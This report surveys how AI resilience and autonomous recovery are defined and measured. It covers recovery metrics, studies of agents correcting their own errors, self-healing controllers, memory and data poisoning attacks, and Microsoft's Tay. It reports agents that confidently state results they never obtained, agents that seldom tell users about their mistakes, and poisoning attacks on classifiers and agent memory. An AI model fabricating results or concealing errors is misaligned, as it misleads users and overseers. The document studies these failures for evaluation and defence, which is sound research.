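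The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines resilience slightly differently in different documents. *Towards Resilient Artificial Intelligence* (Eigner, Eresheim and colleagues, 2021) combines these definitions into one with three parts: preparing for disruption, keeping essential functions going during it, and regaining full operation in a time that suits the system's mission. This is much wider than recoverability, since a system that withstands every attack is resilient in this sense without ever recovering from anything. The definition in a draft ISO/IEC standard on systems resilience (2024) is similarly wide and also includes avoiding adversity.

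*AI Resilience* (Spleiss, 2024), a white paper for the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, divides an AI system's resilience into resistance, resilience and plasticity. Resistance is the ability to maintain a required minimum performance despite intrusion, manipulation or misuse. Resilience, in this narrower sense, concerns the time and capability a system needs to return to that minimum after an incident. Plasticity is lasting change, which may be harmful, like a broken bone, or useful, like the effect of training.

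A follow-up article, *AI Resilience & Diversity* (Spleiss, 2024), sets a stricter condition for resilience, requiring the system to return to its previous operating state with no change in functionality.

| Term and source | Includes withstanding the disturbance? | What counts as recovered | Who makes the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverability, *ISO 25010* | No | Affected data recovered and desired state re-established | Not stated |
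| Autonomic recovery index, ISO/IEC | No | Disturbance resolved | The system |
| Resilience, NIST as combined by Eigner and colleagues | Yes | Full operation, in a time that suits the mission | Not stated |
| Resilience, white paper by Spleiss | No | Required minimum performance | Not stated |
| Resilience, article by Spleiss | No | Previous state, functionality unchanged | Not stated |

These differences affect whether a system counts as recovered. Suppose a system normally gets 90% of answers right and its owner requires at least 75%. If it reaches 75% after a failure, it has recovered under the white paper's definition but not under the article's. Only the autonomic recovery index excludes repairs made by people.

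### The score 16:5-8-3

Spleiss's white paper proposes rating AI systems with scores such as 16:5-8-3, where 16 is the sum of the scores for resistance (5), resilience (8) and plasticity (3). It describes the scale as 0 to 10, which must apply to each part, since the total in the example is above 10.

Reporting the parts separately is useful because a system rated 16:8-3-5 would have the same total but be much worse at recovering. Spleiss also suggests that the pattern of scores could help people combine systems with different strengths.

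However, the white paper gives no test procedure, and nobody else has yet defined one. The paper doesn't specify which faults to inject, how long to wait or what result earns an 8 instead of a 5, so two assessors could give the same system very different scores without either making a mistake.

Adding plasticity to the total is also questionable, because a system that changes easily can change for the worse. For example, retraining makes the Rapid Response classifier adaptable, but it also let Huang and colleagues poison the classifier. It's unclear whether the classifier should score high or low for plasticity.

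### Can a system that retrains itself meet the condition?

Restarting a crashed server doesn't change what the software does, so it meets the condition that functionality stay the same. Retraining is harder to classify because it changes a model's weights. If "functionality" means the exact output for every input, almost no retrained model could qualify. If it means the tasks the system can do, a retrained model qualifies as long as it still does them all as well as before.

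Spleiss seems to place retraining under plasticity, which allows a system to match or exceed its old performance "with functional changes". The article compares this to recovery from a brain injury, which doctors call full when the patient can do the same things as before, even if the brain now uses different pathways. A model that performs as before with new weights is similar to such a patient.

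Users care more about how well a system does its tasks than about its weights, so the looser definition of recovery is more practical. Under that definition, testers would have to check much more than the fault itself. For example, a test of general ability alone would have missed the rise in harmful answers that followed some of Kim and colleagues' repairs.

The condition also assumes that the system was sound before the incident. A model poisoned during pretraining may never have had a sound state to return to. For such a model, recovery has to mean reaching the state it would have been in without the poison. A tester can only estimate that state, for example by training a clean model for comparison.

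### Formulas for loss and recovery

Most measures of recovery come from a graph of performance over time. Let *N* be normal performance, *P*(*t*) the performance at time *t* after the failure, *L* the lowest level reached and *E* the level at time *T*, when observation ends.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Depth of loss | *N* − *L* |
| Time to recover | the earliest *t* from which *P*(*t*) stays at or above the target |
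| Share of the loss regained | (*E* − *L*) / (*N* − *L*) |
| Area between normal and disturbed performance | ∫ (*N* − *P*(*t*)) d*t*, from 0 to *T* |
| Share of failures repaired without a person | failures the system repaired alone / all failures |

The area combines the size of a loss with its duration. If performance is 10 percentage points below normal for three hours, the area is 30 point-hours. For a system that answers 1,000 questions an hour, that is 300 extra wrong answers.

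Suppose systems A and B both normally get 90% of answers right, and testers watch each for 24 hours after a failure. A's accuracy falls to 40% and climbs steadily back to 90% in 10 hours. B's accuracy falls only to 70%, climbs steadily to 80% in two hours and stays there.

A's loss starts at 50 points and shrinks evenly to zero over 10 hours, so it averages 25 points and the area is 250 point-hours. B's loss averages 15 points over the first two hours (30 point-hours) and then stays at 10 points for 22 hours (220 point-hours), so its area is also 250 point-hours.

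| Measure over 24 hours | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 50 points | 20 points |
| Time to return to 90% | 10 hours | not reached |
| Time to return to 80% | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Share of the loss regained | 100% | 50% |
| Area | 250 point-hours | 250 point-hours |

Both systems gave the same number of extra wrong answers, but only A recovered fully. An owner who needs at least 70% at all times would still be better off with B, since A spent six hours below that level. With a target of 80%, B recovered four times as fast as A.

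The ranking by area also depends on when the testers stop measuring. After 12 hours, A's area is 250 and B's is 130. After 48 hours, A's is still 250, but B's has grown to 490. A developer could make either system look better by choosing the observation period after seeing the results.

The definition of time to recover has to require a sustained return because test scores vary by chance. If B is stuck at 80% and testers give it 20 new questions every hour, it has about a one-in-five chance of scoring at least 90% (18 right) on any one check. Over 22 checks, it is almost certain to do so at least once. Testers who counted the first good score as recovery would therefore report that B had fully recovered when it was still at 80%.

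### False readings on a simulated power grid

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) applies measures of this kind to an agent that relieves overloaded lines in a small simulated power grid. Every five simulated minutes, the agent reads measurements and may change how the grid is connected. Other programs falsified the measurements without altering the grid, so these tests concern misleading numerical input.

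Tjhay and colleagues compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one under the same conditions. This works better than a fixed baseline when normal performance varies, as it does on a grid that is busier in the evening. They measured performance by the agent's reward at each step, and their area measure is the total difference between the two reward curves. As written, periods in which the disturbed agent does better can cancel out earlier losses in the formula, so a small total doesn't guarantee that nothing went wrong.

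They divided each loss into two periods:

degradation time = time of lowest reward − time the disturbance began

restoration time = time of best later reward − time of lowest reward.

The best later reward may still be well below normal. By this definition, system A's restoration time is 10 hours and system B's is 2 hours, even though B never gets back to 90%. Tjhay and colleagues report the best later reward separately, and readers need both figures.

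Their results show that restoration time can be misleading by itself. When random errors had a 20% chance of starting at each step, the agent kept the grid running for about 95% as long as it did without disturbance. A program trained to do damage cut this to less than 30%. Yet the average restoration time was slightly shorter for the trained attack, at 518 steps (about 43 hours), than for the random errors, at 527 steps (about 44 hours).

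Tjhay and colleagues also measured how closely the state of the disturbed grid matched that of the undisturbed one. Under the trained attack, the state took an average of 1,057 steps to be restored, about twice as long as the reward, so an agent's performance can improve while the system it controls is still in an abnormal state. Under random errors, the state's average restoration time was shorter than the reward's at every error rate tested.

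One of the three disturbing programs falsified measurements at every step, so any improvement came during the disturbance, which mixes robustness with recovery. To apply Linkov and Kott's test of recovery, testers would have to stop the false readings once the agents had lost the same amount of performance.

### Counting repairs made without a person

None of these measures shows whether a person made the repair. System A's curve would look the same whether the software corrected itself or an engineer spent ten hours fixing it. The share of failures repaired without a person does capture this difference, but it depends heavily on which failures testers count.

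Suppose testers inject 100 faults. The system detects 60 and repairs 54 of them without help, engineers repair the other six, and nobody notices the remaining 40. The system repaired 90% of the faults it detected but only 54% of all faults. An operator who relies on the system's log would see the higher figure, because the log omits undetected faults. Fault injection avoids this problem because the testers know how many faults they injected.

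Average repair time can mislead when it covers only the faults a system repairs itself. A system that fixes easy faults in one minute and passes hard ones to engineers will average about one minute. A second system that also repairs some of the hard faults, taking an hour for each, will have a worse average even though it needs less help. Average repair time should therefore be reported with the share of faults the system repaired.

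### Twelve measures of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader set of measures drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with twelve metrics across four dimensions.

| Dimension | Metrics |
|---|---|
| Consistency | same outcome on repeated runs; similar mix of actions; similar order of actions; similar use of resources |
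| Robustness | performance under technical faults, changes to the environment and rewording of the request |
| Predictability | match between confidence and accuracy; ability to tell successes from failures; a combined score for both |
| Safety | how often the agent keeps within its constraints; how serious the violations are |

The metric closest to recovery is fault robustness:

fault robustness = accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, capped at 1.

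An agent that completes 80 of 100 tasks normally and 76 when tools fail scores 0.95. The researchers injected failures in tool calls, authentication and connections to other software, each with a fixed probability of 0.2. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on a set of general research tasks and a simulated airline service desk.

Most agents scored close to the maximum. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores from 0.81 to 1.00. Eight of the 15 agents scored 1.00 and another four scored at least 0.95. One probable reason is that many of these faults are easy to overcome. If each attempt at a tool call has an independent one-in-five chance of failing, the chance that every attempt fails is 4% with one retry and less than 1% with two.

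An agent can have a high ratio and still perform poorly. The least accurate agent on the tracker completed only 16.7% of its tasks but scored 1.00 for fault robustness, because faults didn't make it any worse.

These results provide little evidence about poisoned data or misleading input. Rabanser and colleagues exclude adversarial attacks, and the faults they study tend to be visible. An agent has a reason to try again when a tool times out or returns an error, but it gets no such signal when a tool returns the wrong weight limit for a bridge.

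Another of the twelve metrics, the ability to tell successes from failures, is more relevant to silent failures, because an agent that believes it has succeeded has no reason to start recovering. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded. The metric is the chance that it was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent, which completed 80% of its tasks, scored only 0.54. These agents coped well with faults they could see but were often poor at recognising their own failures.

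### Does recovery need its own dimension?

One argument against a separate dimension for recovery is that the final result already reflects it. If an agent's booking fails and a retry succeeds, the customer has a ticket, and the task counts as a success when fault robustness is measured. More scores also give developers more choice about which to advertise. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability could be divided in other ways.

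But the final result can't distinguish an agent that recovered from one that never needed the broken tool, and it doesn't show how much work the recovery took. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) provides evidence that this matters. The study compared ten designs for embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot, on 400 household tasks in a simulator. Its main measure is roughly

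recovery cost = extra effort during recovery / normal work remaining when the trouble began.

Extra effort includes additional planning and movement, lost progress and added risk. The study also measured instability, which is how much small changes in instructions or conditions disrupt the agent's behaviour. It measured stress capacity as well, which is the most severe disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which the agent still meets minimum standards. The table shows five of the designs.

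| Design | Tasks completed successfully | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |

No design was best on every measure. CoPAL and Reflexion succeeded almost equally often, but Reflexion used 4.8 times as many resources to recover, a difference that success rates alone would not show.

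The researchers also tested whether their metrics measured what they were supposed to. Physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, and the cost rose with the severity of the disturbance (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). These checks are useful but weak, because the metric counts effort beyond what an undisturbed agent needs, so a disturbance should raise it almost by definition. A stronger test would be whether agents that score well in the simulator also recover better on real robots, which the paper leaves to future work.

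A low recovery cost isn't always a good sign. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten designs but completed fewer than 40% of its tasks. It may have abandoned tasks early or had few recoveries to count. Minimising recovery cost alone might therefore produce an agent that abandons tasks too readily. The study also tested changes aimed at particular weaknesses. One reduced recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7 but lowered task completion from 88.7% to 81.9%. Another raised completion from 83.3% to 91.7% but increased recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6.

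Whether recovery should be measured separately probably depends on how long the effects of a failure last. For a short task that starts fresh each time, accuracy under faults and the cost of each run may be enough. But an agent with lasting memory can carry a false weight limit from one task to the next, and a service that runs all day can stay degraded for hours. Those cases need separate measures of recovery time, completeness and cost, because a single ratio of accuracies can't show whether the system is recovering.

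### When a person works with the failing AI

People can also compensate for an AI that hasn't recovered. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) therefore measures how well people keep performing when the AI's advice gets worse. The measure divides a person's performance by their earlier baseline and averages the shortfall over time. Performance above the baseline counts as a shortfall of zero, so good periods can't cancel bad ones.

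Liu reanalysed five earlier studies with 1,074 participants in total. In one, people chose chess moves with advice from an AI. For one group, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% after 20 trials. The share of good final moves dropped from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then rose to 32.8% over the last five. The moves people chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the loss came from the advice.

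The AI's advice in this experiment stayed bad, and the partial improvement came from the people using it. Measuring the people and the AI together would therefore show some recovery, even though the AI itself didn't recover. An owner deciding whether to keep a service running needs this joint measure, but a claim of autonomous recovery must be based on the AI's performance alone. Otherwise, it credits the system with its users' work.

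Tests of people show the same trade-off as tests of models. In a study of art judgements, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right. Liu recommends reporting results for both cases.

Judging one's own performance more accurately may not be enough to correct for wrong AI advice. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people who had misjudged their scores estimate them more accurately, but it did not measurably improve their final answers when the AI's advice was wrong. Liu suggests extending the approach to teams and organisations, where one faulty model could mislead many people at once, but has tested it only on individual decisions.

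### What a recovery test has to specify

Liu argues that a resilience score is meaningful only with the conditions that produced it. The same applies to autonomous recovery. Test results should be reported with a description of the fault, including its severity and whether it produces an error message, because recovering from a crashed tool is very different from recovering from a believable false page.

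The result should also include the time allowed for recovery and how long the system must then maintain its performance. Without both, testers could choose an observation period that favours A or B, or mistake one lucky score for full recovery.

People build every system and prepare its backups, so a definition of recovery without manual repair must state which human help it allows. A sensible rule is to allow only help given before the failure. Under this rule, making a backup in advance is preparation, but choosing which backup to restore is manual repair. Approving a rollback that the system has proposed falls in between, so testers should report it separately.

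The definition of the target level should specify which tasks count and whether the system must regain normal performance or only an acceptable minimum. If the attacker changed the limit of only one bridge, an average over all tasks is too broad to show whether the system has recovered.

Finally, testers must check that the restored state is uncorrupted. They can't use a performance graph to rule out a backdoor, because the depth and area of the loss may both be close to zero. Even a visible improvement can be incomplete, as when Tian and Rizoiu retrained a model on the true capitals.

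A test for an agent that plans deliveries could begin with a false page that gives a bridge's weight limit as 40 tonnes instead of 14, which the agent saves to memory. Without manual repair, the agent would have to start routing every lorry over 14 tonnes away from the bridge within four hours and keep doing so for a day. The testers would then search its memory for the false limit in any wording, and ask for new routes near the bridge both while the false page is still online and after they take it down.

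## Experiments in which systems must recover by themselves

In *Self-Healing Machine Learning*, Rauba, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2024) proposed handing software the four steps an engineer takes to repair a failing model: monitoring (noticing that its results have got worse), diagnosis (working out why), adaptation (trying a fix) and testing (checking that the fix helped).

### Why the cause of a failure matters

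Many systems that adapt to changing data respond to every drop in performance the same way, usually by retraining on the latest data. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a faulty sensor that corrupts 80% of the labels in one batch, leaving them unrelated to the inputs. Retraining on that batch would make the model worse.

Suppose the model chooses between two equally common answers and is normally right 90% of the time. On the faulty batch it will match about half of the random labels and 90% of the sound ones, so its measured accuracy will be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%. The monitor registers a sharp drop, although the model is as good as before. Automatic retraining then replaces it with one trained mostly on random labels. An attacker who could corrupt labels might deliberately trigger the same retraining.

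The diagnosis step gives each possible cause a probability. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts diabetes gets worse, and the diagnosis step assigns 95% to bad data, 3% to a real change in how the disease relates to the measurements, and 2% to a badly fitted model. The system considers either deleting impossible values (such as ages above 200) and retraining, or adding new terms to the model. It tests both options on new data and keeps the better one.

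Rauba and colleagues prove that, if a system picks a cause according to the probabilities in its diagnosis and then picks a repair for that cause, the best diagnosis puts all its weight on one cause. For example, if repairs for bad data leave an error rate of 10% and repairs for a real change leave 30%, a system that picks each cause half the time has an expected error rate of 20%. Any weight on the worse option raises the expected rate above 10%. The proof doesn't help to find the right cause, and a system that puts all its weight on the wrong one has an error rate of 30%.

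The researchers then built a version in which a language model proposes causes and repairs. In a simulated diabetes task, they changed the underlying relationship and corrupted some measurements at the same time.

| Corrupted measurements | Accuracy with no change | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy after diagnosis and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of values in two columns | 44% | 70% | 93% |
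| 5% of values in eight columns | 45% | 50% | 68% |
| 20% of values in three columns | 46% | 61% | 70% |

Retraining worked better than doing nothing here, presumably because the old model no longer fitted the new relationship. The 80% case is a thought experiment. Diagnosis also helped on five public datasets whose inputs the researchers had rescaled. Accuracy rose from about 48% to 70% on poker hands, but only from 53% to 56% on airline data.

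False alarms did little harm because the system applies a repair only if it tests better than doing nothing. However, the diagnosis was most accurate when the corruption was obvious, and a skilled poisoner will try to hide it. Testing repairs also requires a trustworthy sample of recent data. If that sample is poisoned too, the system may choose the repair that best fits the poisoned data.

Much of the later work applies the same loop to language-model agents. The repair then usually corrects a step in a task and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

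### How often agents correct their own mistakes

Agents often fix errors without any added mechanisms. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded attempts at computer and web tasks and found 1,403 errors, of which the agents corrected 725. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model and type of task | Attempts | Errors | Errors corrected | Uncorrected errors per 100 attempts |
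|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, computer use | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 35 |
| Kimi K2.5, computer use | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 31 |
| GPT-5, web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 49 |

Kimi corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer uncorrected, because it made fewer errors overall. Ranking agents by recovery rate can therefore give the wrong order for a user who cares about how many errors remain. The median correction took two steps on computer tasks and three on web tasks, although one took 78.

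Two language models independently went through the records to label the errors. Three researchers then checked every label and reviewed the whole record together whenever the models had disagreed. Each error's label described what the screen or the tool's response would have to show for the problem to be gone, and recovery was counted from the first step at which this appeared in the record. In one case, an agent typed a departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later.

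By this standard, an agent can recover from an error and still fail the task. It can also recover without noticing the error, and in 172 of the 725 recoveries it gave no visible sign of noticing. The researchers could see the models' labels while checking them, which may have swayed their judgement. The data leave out any error that both the models and the researchers missed, and these could easily include false facts that an agent took from a web page.

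Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they corrected every error, compared with 20.6% when they corrected none and 18.0% when they corrected only some. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, because errors are easier to correct in tasks that are easier to complete.

Duan and colleagues recommend leaving an agent alone when it is likely to recover and saving outside help for the other errors. To tell the two apart, they built a predictor that uses the last few steps up to the error. Depending on the agent, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that would remain uncorrected, and about seven in ten of the errors it flagged did remain uncorrected. The study never supplied the help, so it can't show that intervening at those moments would have improved the results.

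### Errors that look like successes

Waiting is also a poor policy when an error can't be undone. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) followed 30 task records step by step to find when each error became impossible to fix. In the nine cases where they could establish the exact moment, the error became impossible to fix as soon as the mistaken action was taken. Another 14 errors were still fixable at the end.

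Dokme and colleagues' main experiment tests whether models can recover from mistakes that cause lasting damage, often without an error message. For example, an agent turns on roaming for the wrong phone line and the tool reports success. They collected 129 such errors from agents' own work, restored the exact situation after each one, and had up to 12 models continue from there. To recover fully, a model had to undo the error, damage nothing else and finish the task. In customer-service tasks, it also had to tell the user about the mistake.

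The most successful model was GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model. It was tested on 75 of the 129 errors, while the ten open-weight models were tested on nearly all of them.

| Help given | Error corrected, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recovery, GPT-6.1-sol | Full recovery, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 16% | 2% |
| Notice that an error occurred | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| Which action was wrong | 27% | 16% | 2% |
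| Repair plan | 43% | 27% | 5% |

These figures are far below the 46% to 66% that Duan and colleagues observed on computer tasks, but the two studies are compatible. A misplaced click is usually visible on the screen, whereas a success message hides the mistake. Dokme and colleagues also kept only errors that still needed repair, which excluded the many slips that an agent fixes within a step or two. Most of their models had to take over from a different agent. The researchers proved that 15 of the errors were impossible to fix from the start, and they found no fix for another 57. In the two sets of tasks that all 12 models attempted, the best model fully recovered from 54% of the errors with a known fix when it had a plan.

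The table also suggests that recovery depends on more than noticing an error. Telling most of these models that something was wrong, or even which action to undo, made almost no difference, because they needed to know what to do next.

Completing a task is weak evidence that an agent recovered from an error. In one set of tasks involving everyday apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the original test left the error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Users would rarely have heard about such errors from most models. In customer-service runs without a repair plan, GPT-6.1-sol mentioned the error 74% of the time, but no other model did so more than 6% of the time. In another set of tasks, agents with a repair plan later undid 13 of the 84 corrections they had made.

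### Loud and quiet faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether an error message affects recovery. Six models worked through 24 tasks while software caused one fault per run. In three kinds of fault, a tool returned an error because it had timed out, disappeared or changed the name of an input. In the fourth, it returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

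Agents treated the tool's result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs in which the tool had worked properly, so only about 32 of the 58.8 percentage points reflect detection of wrong values. The rates for the three types of explicit error were within half a percentage point of one another, although these errors call for different responses. This suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message and seldom checked the content.

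Two obvious remedies did not help. Models with an extra reasoning stage noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action more often but recovered about equally often. Adding an instruction to check every result made no measurable difference in the one pair of models that received it. Kraishan contrasts this with 2024 work by Sun and colleagues, in which a short warning did help models that had to judge a single result. Such a warning may have less effect on an agent in the middle of a long task. The models tested were relatively old (Claude Haiku 4.5 and versions of DeepSeek and Qwen3), so newer ones may do better.

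Kraishan counted a run as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, because the models behave partly at random. Runs with wrong values recovered 60.4% of the time, so wrong values looked almost harmless by this measure. But the measure covers only what the agent changed in its environment. An agent that reads a false weight limit and repeats it to a driver would count as recovered, because it has changed nothing in that environment.

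*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) tested agents on realistic faults such as locked databases and incomplete query results. The agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of cases. In 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, the agent ended by confidently giving a result it had never obtained, which concealed a fault that would otherwise have been visible. A monitor that compared the agent's claims with the tools' output reduced the fabrication.

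### Adding diagnosis and targeted repair

If agents mostly lack a plan, the software around them could supply one. For *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026) built a controller that classifies each fault and applies a matching repair. It waits and retries after a timeout, corrects malformed inputs, replaces stale documents with fresh ones, and consults another source when two disagree. The number of attempts is limited.

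The experiment compared the controller with simpler methods on 100 artificial tasks in which each tool-using step had a set chance of failing. Under high stress, that chance was 40% or 50%. The last two columns come from a separate comparison that gave each method the same number of repair attempts, at failure rates of 20% and 40%.

| Method | Success, all fault levels | Success, high stress | Success, one repair attempt | Success, five repair attempts |
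|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence, no repair | 70.1% | 49.3% | – | – |
| Retry | 94.5% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 99.2% |
| Replan from the start | 93.8% | 85.2% | 88.2% | 99.3% |
| Diagnosis and targeted repair | 98.8% | 97.3% | 94.0% | 100.0% |

Diagnosis helped most when the system had few attempts. With five attempts, plain retrying was less than one percentage point behind diagnosis, so an operator whose tools are cheap and safe to call again may have little reason to build anything more complex. Retrying is riskier with payments, because a refund that times out may already have gone through.

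Suresh Babu and Agrawal also removed parts of the controller one at a time. Without the part that identifies the fault, success fell from 99.3% to 95.7%. It fell by the same amount when the controller could no longer match the repair to the fault, as expected, because a diagnosis helps only if it affects the response. Removing the final check on results had no effect in this test, where every fault was detectable.

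The monitor in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) learns the normal relationship between a tool's inputs and its results. When a result breaks the pattern, the monitor gives the agent a description of the problem and a list of tools that might help. The list produced the improvement, and the more detailed diagnosis added little. Similarly, in *SecondChance*, models gained much more from a repair plan than from learning which action was wrong. The diagnosis does matter in Suresh Babu and Agrawal's controller, but only because fixed rules turn it into an action.

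The size of the controller's advantage is less certain than the table suggests. The paper describes the faults as matched across methods, but the random seed that generated them also depended on the method, so each method may have faced a slightly different set. The authors also wrote the tasks and the rules for repairing them, so every fault belonged to a class that the controller was already designed to handle.

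### Checking results that look right

In another test, Suresh Babu and Agrawal made tools return plausible but wrong results with no error message. The five versions without a checker returned wrong answers in 13.2% to 17.6% of runs and repaired none of them. With a checker, the controller caught and repaired every one.

The perfect score depends on the checker having judged results by the tasks' own success criteria, which is close to having the answer key. A delivery company with a reliable table of bridge limits could check an agent's figure in the same way, but if the only source is the web page the agent has just read, a checker may accept the same false limit. The result does show that the controller can use a rejection as a signal to start repairs, though the hard part in practice is producing a reliable rejection.

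The same test shows roughly how noisy these comparisons are. None of the five versions without a checker detected anything, so they should have scored nearly the same on identical faults. Their scores differed by up to 4.4 percentage points, about as much as the controller's overall lead over retrying. Under high stress, the controller led by more than ten points, which is harder to attribute to luck.

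A smaller trial used a live language model to choose the tools and write the answers. All three methods completed all 30 of their runs, so the trial could not show which was best. In a separate comparison, success was 100% with the checker and 96.7% without it, a difference of one run in 30.

### Rerouting around a broken tool

Some repairs don't require a language model. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) represents tools as points in a network and gives each connection a weight. A standard algorithm finds the route from the request to the goal with the lowest total weight. When a tool fails, the software sets the weights of its connections to infinity and calculates the route again. For example, a refund normally goes through one payment company and an email confirmation, with a total weight of 4. If both fail, the new route uses another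 payment company and a text message, with a total weight of 6.

The system needs only one calculation, however many tools have failed. It consults the language model only when no route is left or when a request looks risky, such as a refund of $15,000. In 19 scenarios, it called the model 9 times, while an agent that consulted the model at every decision called it 123 times. Both handled all 19 scenarios correctly. A fixed workflow with backups for single failures handled 16 correctly. In the other three, several tools failed at once and the workflow skipped a step without reporting it. In one of these, a customer with a valid travel booking never received the confirmation.

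Bholani tested the routing logic with mock tools and a mock model, so the results give little evidence about how it would work with real services. People also have to draw the map and list the backups in advance. This preparation isn't manual repair, but the system can't find a substitute that nobody thought of.

The lowest-weight route may also leave out something useful. In the content-moderation scenarios, several classifiers were supposed to examine a post, but the router used only two tools even when everything worked, while the model-driven agent used six. The algorithm presumably needed only one classifier to reach the end of the map. Bholani counts these outcomes as correct, though a moderator might want the other classifiers' results.

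Bholani promises that every failure will appear as either a new route or a request for help, but this holds only when the system detects that a tool has failed. Bholani did not test tools that return incorrect data.

### Recovery after poisoning or misinformation

Very few experiments plant poisoned data or misinformation and then measure whether the system recovers without help. Tjhay and colleagues' tests with false readings on a simulated power grid come close, but one of their three attacks never paused. *SHIELDA* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 36 things that can go wrong in an agent, including poisoned memories and poisoned knowledge bases, and ways of handling them. Its only demonstration of recovery is a case study of one agent whose own faulty reasoning caused the problem.

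The closest evidence on language-model agents comes from *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), which tested whether agents given documents containing false details would save those details and later act on them. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 2% of cases against Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% against Llama 4 Maverick. The models differed mainly in what they saved. For each model, the share of false details it saved was within 15 percentage points of the share that later took effect. Agents that had saved a false detail therefore seldom avoided acting on it, and when they did, it may have been by luck rather than because they had corrected the error.

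A system can resist misleading inputs by refusing to save suspicious material, but it may then lack genuine information it needs later. GPT-6 Luna saved none of eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents, and for 5% of later requests it lacked a detail it needed.

Deleting a false memory may not be enough for recovery. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) points out that restoring the correct database entries doesn't remove conclusions the model has already drawn and still has in its context. An agent could have the correct bridge limit back in its memory and still follow a route it planned using the wrong one. The paper proposes tracing which conclusions depend on the false entry and removing those as well. Researchers have begun to build tests for this kind of repair. *When Evidence Changes* (2026), which evaluates how agents repair their memories, cites MemSecBench,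 a benchmark that follows poisoned memories from storage to repair.

Poison in a model's weights is even harder for the self-healing loop to handle. Rauba and colleagues use a language model to diagnose problems, and a poisoned model might misdiagnose itself. A separate model could make the diagnosis instead, but it might have been trained on the same poisoned web pages.

The test in *MeshHeal* (2026) could be adapted to study recovery from data poisoning. In the original test, a network of agents handles 504 tasks. Halfway through, two agents switch to a weaker model while still advertising the same abilities, and the network has to work out which agents to stop relying on. Researchers could instead switch those two agents to a poisoned model and measure how long the others take to stop passing on its false answers. They would also need a run in which no agents are switched, to measure how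 often the network stops relying on a healthy agent.

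## Case reports of who repaired systems that failed in use

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft took the bot offline within a day because it was posting racist and sexist messages. Outsiders who want to learn how a company handled a failure like this depend on what the company and reporters chose to write down.

Case reports often don't distinguish containment, which stops a failure from doing more harm, from repair, which removes its cause. A driverless car that pulls over when it can't interpret the road ahead has contained the problem automatically, but the next car will have the same trouble at the same spot until someone changes the software.

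### Tay and its users

In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft blames a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users, who exploited a vulnerability. The company says it had built filters and stress-tested the bot but had overlooked this kind of attack. Rempe (2025), in *When AI Breaks Bad*, an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, says instead that Tay learned in real time from Twitter with no moderation. Microsoft's account seems more likely on this point, since filters can miss an attack that nobody expected.

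According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account. Over 24 hours, that averages 4,000 an hour, so even a short delay in suspending it let through a large number of posts, though many were presumably harmless.

Users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but how they did it is less clear. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that the bot began by parroting people and later produced offensive remarks of its own. Parroting requires no change to a model, and Microsoft could have ended it by blocking the function that users were abusing. If Tay had also learned from its conversations, this was data poisoning, and Microsoft would have had to remove what the bot had learned or go back to an earlier version. Microsoft did not explain whether Tay had learned from its conversations.

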